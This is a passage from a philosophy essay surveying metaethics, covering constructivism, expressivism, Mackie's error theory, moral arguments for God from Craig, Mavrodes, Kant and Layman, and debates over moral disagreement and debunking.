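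Step 6 seems the weakest. I can understand that Ben's pain gives him a reason to see a dentist without it giving me a reason to do anything. Korsgaard argues that if someone asks me to stop hurting them, I can't hear their words as mere noise, because I understand them as offering a reason. But I may understand the reason without sharing it, just as I understand why a chess opponent attacks my queen.

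G. A. Cohen raised another problem, using the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of honour. His practical identity as a Mafioso seems to oblige him to kill people. Korsgaard accepts that this obligation is in a sense real, but thinks that if he reflected far enough, he would find a deeper obligation to give up the role. How convincing her reply is depends on whether steps 4 to 7 work.

David Enoch objects to the whole strategy. Suppose Korsgaard has shown that anyone who acts must value humanity. Someone could answer that they don't care about being an agent and are happy to be a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but without its commitments. The obvious reply is that nobody can opt out of agency. Even someone who asks why they should be an agent is looking for a reason, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give someone a reason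 to play it well. A person whose kidnappers forced them to play chess for life would have to follow the rules, but could still wonder why they should care about checkmate.

Enoch's comparison isn't entirely fair, because a reluctant chess player can judge the game by other values, but nobody has values without being an agent. Still, this reply shows at most that we can't justifiably complain about having to be agents, not that agents must value each other.

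### The coherent Caligula

Sharon Street, who also has an influential evolutionary argument against moral realism, agrees with Korsgaard that values come from people's attitudes. But Street doesn't think having values commits anyone to any particular ones. On her view, a person has a reason to do something if that follows from their values together with the non-moral facts, so someone whose values are different enough will have different reasons.

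People can still be wrong about what they have reason to do. Suppose Ann values her health above everything else and believes smoking is good for her. She thinks she has a reason to smoke, but because smoking harms her health, her own values imply that she doesn't. A slave owner who believes suffering matters, but keeps slaves because he thinks they don't feel much, makes the same kind of mistake. People can also overlook what their values imply, or have values that conflict.

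The hard case for Street is the ideally coherent Caligula, whom the philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced in a discussion of Korsgaard. This Caligula wants above all to torture people for fun. He knows all the facts and has made no error in reasoning, and none of his other values conflict with his love of torture. Street's theory implies that he has every reason to torture people. It also implies that someone who doesn't care about a drowning child, and has no other value that makes the child matter, has no reason to save the child, even if doing so would be no trouble.

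Street accepts this but thinks it is less shocking than it sounds. The real Roman emperor was almost certainly not coherent, since he presumably wanted some people's love or respect and resented cruelty to himself. Someone with none of the ordinary human attachments that would conflict with torture would be more like an alien. Street thinks it is no great surprise if such a creature has no reason to be kind, and that the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to lock it up.

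Street's reply makes the example less disturbing by making it remote, but the problem remains. Many people think the victims' agony is a reason for *anyone* to stop, including an alien, and Street has to say they are wrong. Real people's values can also be coherent enough to raise the same problem. A man who is kind to his family and indifferent to foreigners may have no deeper value that commits him to caring about foreigners. On Street's view, he could be as well informed as anyone and still have no reason not to profit from their misery.

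### Expressing disapproval

Expressivists instead ask what people are doing when they call something wrong. In 1936, A. J. Ayer said that "stealing money is wrong" states nothing that could be true or false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, the sentence is like "Stealing money!!" said in a special tone of disapproval. Ayer thought that people who argue about ethics are really arguing about the facts. If they agree on all the facts and one of them still doesn't disapprove, he said, only abuse is left. On this view, someone who approves of stealing may be misinformed, but the approval itself can't be mistaken.

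Ayer's view explains why moral judgements tend to move people to act. Charles Stevenson improved it by pointing out that attitudes, like beliefs, can conflict. If Ann opposes abortion and Beth supports it, they disagree in attitude, so they have something to argue about, which they did not have under Brandt's analysis of wrongness.

But moral sentences also turn up in places where nobody is disapproving of anything. Peter Geach, building on a point by the logician Gottlob Frege, drew attention to inferences like this:

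1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

This argument is clearly valid. Someone who says the first line may well be expressing disapproval of lying. But people can accept the second line even if they see nothing wrong with lying, so "lying is wrong" doesn't express disapproval there. If the words mean something different in the two lines, the argument fails for the same reason as "Ann sat by the bank; if Ann sat by the bank, she was near money; so Ann was near money", where the first "bank" is the side of a river. Philosophers call this the *Frege–Geach problem*. Questions raise it too, since someone can ask whether lying is wrong without disapproving of it.

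Simon Blackburn suggested that the second line expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not minding getting a little brother to lie. Someone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third then has the combination they disapprove of. Critics replied that this is a kind of hypocrisy, not a mistake in logic. If I disapprove of people who envy their friends and then envy mine, I have fallen short of my own standards, but I haven't contradicted myself.

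Gibbard's solution is closer to ordinary logic. He thinks calling an act wrong expresses acceptance of norms about when to feel guilt and anger. He considers every possible combination of a complete description of the facts and a complete set of norms. Someone who says lying is wrong rules out every combination whose norms permit lying. Someone who accepts the second line rules out every combination whose norms forbid lying but permit getting a little brother to lie. In every combination that remains, the norms forbid getting a little brother to lie, so the conclusion follows.

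This shows how moral inferences could work, provided that expressivists can explain why accepting a norm is inconsistent with rejecting it. Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 that the word "not" makes this difficult. There are three places to put "not" in "Ann thinks that lying is wrong". Ann might *not* think that lying is wrong, perhaps because she has never considered it. She might think that lying is *not* wrong, or that *not* lying is wrong. But "Ann disapproves of lying" has only two places for "not". We can say that she doesn't disapprove of lying or that she disapproves of not lying, but neither means that she thinks lying is acceptable. Expressivists can add an attitude of tolerating something, but they must then explain why tolerating lying is inconsistent with disapproving of it. Philosophers still disagree about whether they have a good explanation.

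### "Even if we all approved of it"

Blackburn wants expressivists to be able to say almost everything that realists say, a project he calls *quasi-realism*. The most important test is the claim that cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it. Blackburn reads this claim as a moral judgement, though it sounds like a statement of moral realism. When we make it, we imagine a world in which everyone enjoys cruelty and respond with the attitudes we have now. We are against the cruelty there too, because it hurts its victims just as much. Saying that cruelty would be fine if we approved of it would express an attitude most of us find repellent, that of someone who cares about public opinion and not about pain.

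I think Blackburn's ingenious account captures what people usually mean. Someone who says that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever anyone thought is normally objecting to people who kick dogs, not taking a position in metaethics. A realist may still be dissatisfied, because the people in the imagined world can say with equal sincerity that cruelty would be fine even if everyone disapproved of it. Blackburn will sincerely say that they are wrong, but in saying so he is again expressing his opposition to cruelty.

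Blackburn also has to explain what I am thinking when I admit that I might be wrong. He suggests I am imagining that I could improve, for example by learning more or becoming more sympathetic, and would then change my mind. Andy Egan pointed out a problem with this in 2007. Suppose some of my moral views are so deep that no change I would count as an improvement would lead me to give them up. Then it seems that those views can't be mistaken, although other people's deepest views can be, because theirs might survive every change that *they* would count as an improvement and still be ones I reject. So each of us would have a guarantee against fundamental error that nobody else has. An expressivist could reply that I don't know which of my views are that deep, or that a change can be an improvement even if I wouldn't now recognise it as one. The second reply seems better, but the expressivist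 would then have to explain what makes a change an improvement if nobody's attitudes do.

### The Euthyphro question without God

Socrates's question to Euthyphro also applies to the view that humans make morality. We can ask whether ideal observers would disapprove of cruelty because it is wrong, or it is wrong because they would disapprove of it.

If ideal observers disapprove of an act because it is wrong, then it was wrong before they disapproved. They would be excellent guides to morality, as a good thermometer is to temperature, but they wouldn't make anything right or wrong. Firth can't accept this, since his observers don't start out knowing any moral facts.

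If cruelty is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it, we can ask what that disapproval is based on. The natural answer is that cruelty causes terrible suffering. This avoids the charge that the observer's reactions are arbitrary, much as theists do by saying that God has reasons for his commands. But it leads to the problem that Wielenberg raised for Adams. If the suffering is a good enough reason for an ideal observer to disapprove, it seems to be a good enough reason for the rest of us not to be cruel, and the observer isn't needed.

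Firth's theory also has a version of the problem of horrendous commands. A theist can say that God is necessarily loving and so couldn't command the torture of children. Firth's observer, however, is a normal human being who is impartial and unusually well informed, and what is normal for humans could have been different. If we had evolved to enjoy the sight of suffering, such an observer might have enjoyed it too. Firth could require the observer to be kind, but Russ Shafer-Landau has argued that constructivists face a dilemma. If they describe their ideal judges in moral terms, they rely on moral facts that the judges didn't make. If they don't, they can't guarantee that the judges won't approve of something monstrous.

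Some philosophers tie wrongness to how observers would react given human nature *as it actually is*, so that torture would still be wrong in a world where humans had evolved to enjoy it. Our reactions would set the standard even there. But creatures in that world could tie "wrong" to their own reactions in the same way, and it would be hard to explain why our meaning matters more than theirs, except that it is ours.

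Harman and Street accept that nothing is right or valuable before people agree on something or value something. They can say that this isn't arbitrary, because there is no earlier standard for people to ignore. Theists who think that God's will creates all value can say the same about God. But Harman's theory doesn't let him say that the contented killer ought to stop, and Street's doesn't let her say that Caligula has a reason to stop. Theists don't have this particular problem, since God's commands apply to Caligula whether he likes them or not. Korsgaard would also avoid it if her argument worked, because every agent would then be committed to the same basic value.

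Cudworth's question about commands also applies to agreements. If people had no prior duty to keep agreements, it is hard to see how making one could bind them. Harman replies that to agree, in his sense, is just to intend to do your part, so anyone who has agreed is already motivated to do it. That explains why people keep agreements but not why they should. If I change my mind after careful thought and no longer intend to do my part, I seem to have left the agreement and to be free of the obligation.

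Expressivists have the best answer to the Euthyphro question. They can say that we disapprove of cruelty because it hurts, and that it is wrong for the same reason, not because we disapprove of it. Psychology and history explain why humans have this attitude, but that explanation isn't a reason why cruelty is wrong. Theists who think that wrongness consists in God's prohibition can't separate the two questions in this way. But expressivists can give this answer only if moral sentences can appear in "because" claims without stating the kind of facts realists believe in, so they still need to solve the Frege–Geach problem.

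### Making values without choosing them

Hardly anyone in this debate believes that we could have made morality however we liked, or could change it tomorrow, though the claim that humans make morality suggests this. English is entirely a human creation, but if I decide that "cat" will mean dog from now on, people will misunderstand me.

Even if morality is an agreement, people can't agree to just anything. Harman borrows an example from Hobbes. I can't sincerely agree to let my society kill me without a struggle, because I know I would fight back when the time came, and I can't intend to do what I know I won't do. Harman thinks this is why people believe in a right to self-defence. He allows that a person can have a private morality, like the pacifist who says it would be wrong for him to take part in killing but won't say so of anyone else. But such pacifists don't usually feel they could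 drop the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

Street's Caligula can't make torture bad for himself by announcing that it is, and someone who loves her children can't make their deaths unimportant by deciding not to care. Sartre came closer to saying that we choose our values. But on most of the other views, deciding to call cruelty good would leave it as wrong as before. Ideal observers would still disapprove of it. If an expressivist took a drug that would make him approve of cruelty, he would believe, until it took effect, that he was about to become a danger to others.

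Under simple cultural relativism, powerful people have the most scope to change what is right. A dictator who announces that it is good to torture prisoners is still wrong on this view, as long as his society's standards condemn it. But if he controls its schools and newspapers for fifty years, and its fundamental standards change to approve of torturing prisoners, his claim becomes true. On Wong's view, he might still be wrong, because a morality needs more than acceptance to be true.

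## Would there be moral facts if there were no God?

Harman and Street can't say that a contented killer has a reason to stop. J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who taught at Oxford, thought that people who call a killing wrong mean that the killer has a reason to stop whatever he cares about. He thought they were mistaken, because nothing in the world gives people reasons regardless of what they care about. He allowed that this might be different if there were a God. Many Christians agree with him about that, but they think killing is plainly wrong and conclude that there is a God.

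Both sides accept roughly the same claim, that if there is no God, there are no objective moral facts. Secular realists have to reject it.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

Mackie opened *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by announcing that there are no objective values. Most philosophers regard him as the leading error theorist, although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this. (The later chapters of his book do recommend a morality, as its subtitle suggests.)

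*Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a set of lecture notes, compares the usual reading of Mackie's argument to an argument against phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed in. If phlogiston existed, everything flammable would contain it and give it off when burning. Nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston. On this reading, Mackie likewise argues that if moral values existed, they would be *objectively prescriptive*, which means roughly that they would direct people's actions whatever anyone wanted. He concludes that there are no moral values because nothing is like that.

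Mackie's model for such a value was Plato's Form of the Good, which nobody could know without pursuing it. He said an objective good would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. This combines two ideas. The first is that knowing an act to be right would make people want to do it. The second is that objective wrongness would, as Mackie wrote in 1982, give an agent reasons "independent of that agent's desires or purposes". In response to the first, The Secular Frontier's *J.L. Mackie's Argument from Queerness against Objective Values* argues that intelligent psychopaths understand moral claims without being motivated by them. Realists can therefore drop the first idea, but they still have to deal with the second.

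Many reasons depend on what a person wants. If the last bus leaves at eleven, Ann has a reason to leave the party before then, but only if she wants to take the bus home. But most people think Ann has a reason to help a drowning child even if she doesn't care about children or about being good. Mackie couldn't see what could make this true.

Mackie's worry goes beyond whether scientists can study moral facts. Scientists can't observe numbers either, and Anandi Hattiangadi has pointed out that moral facts would be odd even compared with numbers. A moral fact would require people to act in certain ways, whereas nobody has to do anything just because seventeen is prime. So Parfit's comparison between moral and mathematical truths answers only part of the worry.

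Oddity alone is fairly weak evidence against moral facts, since consciousness is also unlike anything else and it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an error theorist could instead argue that all reasons for action depend on people's ends. That argument is better, but a realist will cite the drowning child as a counterexample.

Other realists accept what Mackie says about reasons but deny that morality needs the kind he rejects. Railton, for instance, thinks Hume's knave acts wrongly even if he has no reason to stop. David Lewis thought Mackie was right strictly speaking, because nothing could do everything we expect of a value, but that loosely speaking we could call whatever comes closest a value. He called the choice between these ways of speaking "mainly a matter of temperament". If so, there may be no fact about whether Railton's account describes morality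 or something else.

### Mackie's concession

Mackie was an atheist, but in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) he granted that objective values would be evidence for a god. In a passage that the Secular Frontier quotes, he says that moral properties are too odd to have come about "in the ordinary course of events" without an all-powerful god to create them.

Mackie reasoned that we understand how a person can see something as to be done, because people have purposes. If something is to be done regardless of human purposes, it is natural to suppose that some other mind made it so. Mackie didn't think God could do this with commands, because he agreed with Cudworth that commands bind only those who already ought to obey. Instead, God would create the connection between an act's ordinary features and its moral ones. Cruelty would be wrong because it hurts, and God would have made hurting someone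 count against an act.

But if God made that connection, it seems God could have chosen not to, and then nobody's agony would have mattered. Swinburne and many other theists think that not even God could have made a world in which agony didn't matter. Mackie didn't believe in God, so he didn't have to settle the question.

It's also unclear that God's existence would remove what Mackie found strange about moral facts. Suppose that God wants Street's Caligula to stop torturing people, and Caligula doesn't care what God wants. If he still has a reason to stop, it doesn't depend on his desires, and Mackie couldn't believe in reasons of that kind. If God threatens to punish him, he has an ordinary reason to stop, but only because he doesn't want to suffer. Richard Garner, who shares Mackie's doubts about moral facts, thinks it would be a mistake to expect theism to solve the problem.

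Mackie's concession is most plausible if we think of moral facts as demands, because a demand needs someone to make it. But not all reasons seem to be demands. The pain of a burn gives Ann a reason to take her hand off the stove, even if nobody demands that she do it.

### Mavrodes's crazy world

George Mavrodes, a Christian philosopher, also thought moral facts would be strange in a godless world, but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Religion and the Queerness of Morality* (1986), he describes a world like the one Bertrand Russell believed in, where minds come from mindless matter, there is no afterlife and the human race will eventually die out. The only rewards there are earthly ones, such as sex, a good reputation or a contented old age. If Ann repays a debt or risks her life to save a child, she may therefore suffer a loss that is never made up to her. Mavrodes finds it bizarre that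 she could still be obliged to do these things, and deserve condemnation if she didn't. Piippo (2025), in *George Mavrodes On the Weirdness of Moral Obligations in a Russellian World*, quotes his verdict that "we would be living in a crazy world".

Mavrodes doesn't claim that such a world is impossible, but he denies that evolution would make it any less strange. If groups cooperate better when their members feel they must keep promises, that would explain the feeling, but not why anyone really has to keep a promise.

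Mavrodes seems to have two complaints about Russell's world, one about obligations that leave people worse off and one about how fundamental obligations are. The first isn't persuasive. If Ann borrowed £50, she owes £50, and the debt isn't mysterious just because she would be better off keeping the money. *On Mavrodes' Moral Argument for Adopting Religious Belief* (Stringer, 2013) instead argues that the sacrifice is smaller than it looks, because being a good person, and knowing it, is itself a benefit, and because risking one's life is probably heroism and not a duty. But some people get nothing out of being good, as Stringer admits, and firefighters sometimes do have a duty to risk their lives.

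The other complaint is that values can't be "deep" in a world where mind and purpose arrive late and by accident. This is closer to Mackie's worry. A secular realist can answer that pain also arrived late, but it was bad as soon as animals could suffer, and no further accident was needed to make it bad.

Even if Mavrodes is right about Russell's world, he still has to assume that our world isn't crazy, and he allows that it might be. Stringer thinks this assumption begs the question, and also points out that the argument would support any religion that gives morality a deep enough place in the world, so it gives no special support to Christianity.

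### Craig's argument, and what it does to different people

The version that people are most likely to hear in a public debate is William Lane Craig's:

1. Without God, there would be no objective moral values or duties.
2. But some moral values and duties are objective.
3. So God exists.

Craig calls values "objective" if they are binding independently of human opinion. On Reasonable Faith, he recalls telling students that without God there is no foundation for objective values. To his surprise, they often replied that some things really are right and wrong. He realised that this reply gave him a second premise rather than refuting him.

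The argument is valid, and every moral realist accepts the second premise. The first is harder to defend. CrossExamined's *The Moral Argument for the Existence of God* says that the Holocaust would have been wrong even if the Nazis had won the war and forced everyone to adopt their values. That is true if there are objective moral facts at all, so it supports only the second premise. The article also quotes Craig's comparison with a driver, who has a duty to pull over when told to by a police officer but not by a random person. This shows that some duties need an authority, but a driver's duty not to run people over doesn't seem to depend on the police.

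Craig, quoted in Patheos' *The updated moral argument for God's existence*, says that many atheists accept the first premise. Those who do, like Mackie, have to reject the second to remain atheists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* reasonably concludes that the argument isn't obviously circular, because different unbelievers accept each premise. But to be persuaded, an unbeliever needs a reason to accept both. Smythe and Rectenwald (2011), in *Craig on God and Morality*, reject the first premise, arguing that some moral truths are necessary and hold whether or not there is a God.

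How much the first premise should change someone's mind depends on what they already believe. Suppose Ann is a confident moral realist who leans towards atheism, and Ben is a confident atheist who isn't sure whether there are moral facts. For simplicity, both assume that if there is a God, there are objective moral facts. The percentages below are invented.

| Possibility | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
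|---|---|---|---|---|
| God and moral facts | 30% | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| Moral facts without God | 60% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% | 45% | 90% |

Now suppose Craig convinces them both of his first premise. They have to cross out the middle row and scale up the other two to total 100%. Ann's confidence in God rises from 30% to 75%, enough to make her a theist. Ben's confidence in God rises only from 5% to 10%, while his confidence in objective moral facts falls from 55% to 10%. If he also agrees with Mackie about what moral claims mean, he will probably become an error theorist.

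Someone who started out almost certain that there are moral facts and that there is no God shouldn't give up either belief. That person has good reason to think there is a mistake in any argument that there would be no moral facts without God.

### Adams and Evans

Adams thinks cruelty would still be wrong if there turned out to be no God, so his moral argument is more cautious than Craig's. He argues that there are objective moral obligations, that God is the best explanation for them, and that God therefore probably exists.

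Adams thinks a loving God's commands best explain why obligations hold whatever we think of them and why people who violate them deserve blame. Secular realists can reply that promises and other people's suffering also explain both, as Wielenberg's case of the drinker in the bar suggests.

But an argument from the best explanation can still have some force when there are rival explanations. If atheists can explain obligation at all, Craig's first premise is false, but obligation might still be somewhat more likely if there is a God. Swinburne thinks moral facts make God's existence only a little more probable, as we would expect from someone who thinks the basic moral truths are necessary.

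C. Stephen Evans thinks morality can lead people to God without a formal argument. He calls human value and the authority of moral obligations *natural signs* of God. Moral Apologetics' *My Response to William Lane Craig's Critique of My Divine Love Theory* explains that such signs are widely accessible but easy to resist. That is what we might expect if God wanted people to be able to find him but not be forced to.

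The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who is aware of a moral duty might already be aware of God's law without knowing that it is God's, just as Ann could read a letter from her brother without knowing who wrote it. An argument might help her recognise the handwriting. This is a good account of how ordinary believers could know God through their consciences. But moral experience is awareness of God only if duties are God's laws, and an atheist has no reason yet to think they are.

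### Does God's goodness need an explanation?

Theists who argue this way think moral facts require an explanation. But they seem to need an unexplained moral fact of their own, such as that God is good, in which case they have only moved the point where explanation stops.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that moral truths may seem less odd in a universe that ultimately depends on a person, which is Mavrodes's idea about depth again. The idea has some appeal because morality is largely about how to treat persons, and if God exists, there has always been at least one. But an indifferent or cruel creator would be a person too. The creator's goodness is what would make morality unsurprising, and this answer doesn't explain why the creator is good.

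Mackie thought that even one moral fact would be too strange, so the possibility that one God is simpler than a long list of moral facts doesn't answer his objection either.

Error theorists don't have to explain moral facts, because they believe there are none, but they do have to deny that torturing a child is wrong. Mackie's premises are about what kinds of things the universe could contain, and it's hard to be as confident of any of them as most people are that torturing a child is wrong.

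### Reasons to believe

Suppose Ben looks out the window and sees wet pavements and people shaking out umbrellas. He has a reason to believe it has been raining, even if he had planned a picnic and would rather not believe it. This reason doesn't seem to depend on his desires. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo argues that if Mackie's argument rules out moral facts, it also rules out facts about what we have reason to believe. Nobody would then have any reason to believe anything, including Mackie's conclusion.

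Jonas Olson, an error theorist, accepts that there are no such reasons. He says we can still talk about correct reasoning, as we can talk about correct moves in chess. Chess players have a reason not to move a rook diagonally only because they are playing chess, and people who reason are in a similar position. Olson's view isn't self-refuting, because an argument can have true premises and a true conclusion even if nobody has a reason to believe it. But the view is very hard to accept, because if a doctor ignores a clear test result because she would prefer a different one, her mistake seems worse than failing to play a game she could have declined.

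Error theorists can give a better answer, that moral reasons and reasons for belief are different. Chris Heathwood has suggested that having a reason to believe something just means having evidence that makes it likely. Someone who says "it has almost certainly been raining, but I have no reason to think so" sounds confused, whereas someone who says "he is in agony and I could easily help, but I have no reason to" sounds heartless but perfectly intelligible. If Heathwood is right, reasons for belief are just facts about probability, which needn't trouble Mackie, and moral reasons don't reduce to anything similar. Richard Joyce and Christopher Cowie have also argued that doubts about moral reasons needn't extend to reasons for belief.

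So the comparison makes one version of Mackie's argument look weak, though it doesn't refute error theory. Mackie has to explain why reasons independent of our desires are strange in ethics in particular, rather than just say that such reasons are too strange to exist.

Theists who appeal to Mackie for support also have to answer the comparison with logic. John Stuart Mill observed that people can recognise a principle as binding without thinking that anyone laid it down. Believing both that it is raining and that it isn't is a mistake, whether or not anyone forbids it. Adams replies that someone who makes a mistake in logic may feel silly but has no reason to feel guilty, so moral obligation might need God even if logic doesn't. That distinction is fair, but a theist who accepts Mill's point about logic can't argue that norms in general would be impossible without God, as some theists do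 when they say that atheists can't account for reasons of any kind.

### Kant's argument from hope

Immanuel Kant also argued from morality to God, in his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), but he didn't think that God makes acts right or wrong. He thought reason alone shows us our duties. His argument is about what a person who accepts those duties has to hope for, and it goes roughly like this:

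1. Morality requires us to aim at the *highest good*, a world in which people are virtuous and are happy because they deserve to be.
2. We can't have a duty to aim at something unless it is possible.
3. The highest good is possible only if nature works in such a way that acting morally helps to bring it about.
4. We have little evidence that nature works like this by itself, since good people often suffer and bad people often prosper.
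5. So a moral person has to assume that there is a God who arranged nature with this end in view.

Kant concludes from this that we, as people who have to act, ought to believe that God exists. He doesn't conclude that God exists or even probably exists. He also doesn't think we should do our duty in order to be happy.

Adams objects that we may have a duty only to get as close to the highest good as we can. Doctors can work to reduce disease without believing they will ever abolish it. Kant himself admits at one point that it might be enough to believe that God is *possible*.

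The argument also looks like wishful thinking. Adams has suggested that people who see no moral order in the universe may become demoralised and try less hard to be good. This might well be true, but it would give us a reason to want a moral order, not evidence that there is one. Kant replies that reasoning about evidence can't settle whether God exists, and that we have to act in the meantime. He thinks the belief meets a need of reason itself, and so isn't just something we would like to be true. That reply has some force for people who think the evidence is evenly balanced, but much less for those who think the evidence is against God, because they would have to believe what they think is probably false.

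### Layman's argument about sacrifice

In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick worried about a related conflict. It seemed reasonable to him both to seek one's own happiness and to give it up when duty requires. He thought we can hope that happiness and duty will agree in the end only if there is a God, but he didn't take this as proof that God exists.

C. Stephen Layman turned this conflict into an argument for God in *God and the Moral Order* (2002). By a "sacrifice", Layman means a permanent loss that nothing ever makes up for. The first stage of his argument is:

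1. In every actual case, people have most reason to do what morality requires.
2. If there is no God and no life after death, morality sometimes requires a great sacrifice for a fairly modest benefit.
3. Someone who has to make such a sacrifice in order to do what morality requires doesn't have most reason to do it.
4. So there is a God or life after death, or both.

Layman supports the second and third premises with the case of Ms Poore, who has worked hard all her life and is still very poor. She could steal a large sum from someone so rich that the theft would do little harm, and she almost certainly wouldn't get caught. She will probably be poor until she dies unless she takes the money, which would let her treat a painful illness, heat her home and get an education. Layman thinks that stealing would be wrong, but that the strongest reasons favour it if this life is all she has.

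Some philosophers say that virtue is its own reward. Layman responds with the example of Ms Goodwin, an honest woman serving life in prison on false charges. She lives on bread and water, and her family believes she is guilty. The warden offers to free her if she helps him steal some money. It's hard to believe that her good character makes up for a lifetime in that cell. One theft wouldn't ruin her character either, because people can do wrong once without becoming generally dishonest.

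According to Layman, these conflicts never arise if God exists, because doing wrong alienates a person from God, which is never in anyone's long-term interest. So the theft would be bad for Ms Poore too, however comfortable it made her.

An atheist can reject the first premise and say that people sometimes have stronger reasons to do wrong. Layman replies that using Ms Poore against this premise begs the question because it assumes that there is no God, but the atheist doesn't have to assume that. If Layman's other two premises are true, the first can be true only if there is a God or an afterlife, so anyone who doubts that either exists should doubt the first premise just as much. Layman points out that if the premise is false, a person who is completely committed to morality will sometimes act on the weaker reasons, which is an unwelcome result but might be true.

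One of Layman's own examples also casts doubt on the second premise. He imagines a moral theory that requires you to give up your annual two-week holiday to cure someone's minor headache. He thinks we would reject this theory because it gives too little weight to your own interests. But if morality gives weight to a lost holiday, it should give even more to a lifetime of poverty. Then perhaps it isn't wrong for Ms Poore to steal. Anyone who is certain that it is wrong may be just as certain that she has most reason not to steal, and will reject the third premise instead.

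Layman still has to argue from "God or life after death" to God. The main alternative he considers is reincarnation under a law of karma, without any deity. Such a law would have to fit a person's circumstances in the next life to every choice and intention in this one. Layman thinks a system so complicated, and so well suited to justice, would be evidence of a designer. This is plausible if karma works anything like a court. But someone who already accepts unexplained laws of nature might accept an unexplained moral law as well.

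Even if Layman's whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show that God makes theft wrong. His second premise is that if there is no God and no afterlife, people like Ms Poore still have a duty not to steal. Craig's first premise is that without God they would have no objective duties, so he and Layman can't both be right about a world without God.

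## How could anyone know an objective moral fact?

Craig and Layman start from things they expect people to know already, such as that torturing children is wrong. But if moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, it isn't obvious how anyone could know them. Nobody can weigh wrongness or see it through a microscope. Whole societies have been sure that slavery was acceptable, presumably as sure as we are that it is wrong.

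### Monogamy and ways of life

Mackie argued that objective values would be strange, and he also argued against them from moral disagreement. Some societies let a man have several wives and others condemn it. If there is an objective fact about this, one group has found it and the other has missed it, although neither seems to have investigated the question. Mackie thought it more likely that people come to approve of the customs they live by. Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* quotes his view that "people approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous way of life", and not the other way round.

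Scientists disagree too, and nobody concludes from this that there are no scientific facts. Mackie replied that scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, whereas more evidence about marriage wouldn't obviously lead the two societies to agree.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, realists usually reply that people disagree less than it seems, and that error theory isn't the best explanation of the disagreement that remains. People who burned witches believed that witches killed children by magic, and most of us would also want to stop someone who could do that. Slave owners had a large financial interest in believing that slavery was permissible. Two societies might agree that marriage should provide for children, but have different marriage customs because one has lost many of its men in war. Both customs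 could then be right, because the circumstances differ.

Mackie replied that people don't usually work out their views from general principles like this, and that some customs just strike them as outrageous. That is true, but how people arrive at a view doesn't settle what would make it correct. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, found that some of the several arguments from disagreement he examined clearly fail, while others only set realists a challenge they may be able to meet. Philosophers also disagree about moral realism itself, with no sign that more evidence will settle it, yet Mackie presumably thought there was a fact about whether moral realism is true.

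### What sixty societies praise

How much people disagree about basic principles is partly an empirical question. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse published a study of 60 societies from around the world, using more than 600 anthropological sources. They looked for passages about seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. They recorded whether the people described thought the behaviour was morally good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, people thought it was good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone.

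This is good evidence that some principles are very widespread, though not every source mentioned all seven. But the study doesn't show how people rank these principles when they conflict, or whom they count as part of their group. A society that values courage and loyalty may praise those traits in its slave raiders. Klenk, a philosopher at Utrecht, also draws on recent ethnographic findings to argue that actual disagreement about the relevant moral beliefs is implausible.

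Apparent moral disagreements can be hard to interpret. Some writers say that the Hopi of Arizona, unlike most Westerners, see nothing wrong with hurting animals for trivial reasons. But Raibley, reviewing Thomas Pölzler's book *Moral Reality and the Empirical Sciences*, reports that many Hopi in Richard Brandt's study did call it wrong, although this had little effect on how they behaved. Plenty of people who eat factory-farmed meat also call it wrong. When a Southerner in the United States says that a man was "justified" in fighting someone who insulted him, he might mean only that other people would accept it.

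Pölzler thinks that error theorists need disagreements that would survive agreement about all the nonmoral facts, and suggests that they look at moral philosophers. Disagreement among philosophers seems a better example than disagreement about monogamy. Philosophers know the same facts about a doctor who could kill one patient to save five, have thought about such cases for decades, and still disagree about which principles explain them. A realist can say that some moral questions are very hard, or even have no answer, and still hold that the easy ones have objective answers.

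### Would we believe it anyway?

Even if everyone agreed, they might all agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. Gilbert Harman, the relativist who imagined the contented killer, raised this worry in 1977. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." If there had been no proton, there would probably have been no trail, so the trail is evidence for protons. Suppose you turn a corner, see some children setting fire to a cat, and think that this is wrong. We can explain why you think so by what you saw and how your parents raised you, and we don't seem to need to assume that it really is wrong.

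Nicholas Sturgeon answered that we use moral facts to explain things all the time. For example, we think Hitler did what he did partly because he was morally depraved, and that he wouldn't have done it otherwise. Likewise, if the children with the cat hadn't been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking it, and you wouldn't have thought what they were doing was wrong.

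Harman's defenders will say that this changes too much. They will say we should keep the fire and the cat's pain, remove only the wrongness, and ask whether you would still think the act was wrong. You surely would. But if moral facts can't vary on their own, an act exactly like this one would have to be wrong too, so the test describes an impossible situation. The test would also cast doubt on much else. In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane points out that if atoms arranged in the shape of a chair somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still believe that they did. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that they are sitting on a chair.

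It is less clear that Hitler's *depravity* explains anything that his hatred and ambition don't. A naturalist can say that his depravity consisted partly in those traits and still explains what he did, just as a football team can win because it is strong, even though its strength consists in what its players can do. Non-naturalists like Enoch can't say this, because they think moral facts don't cause anything.

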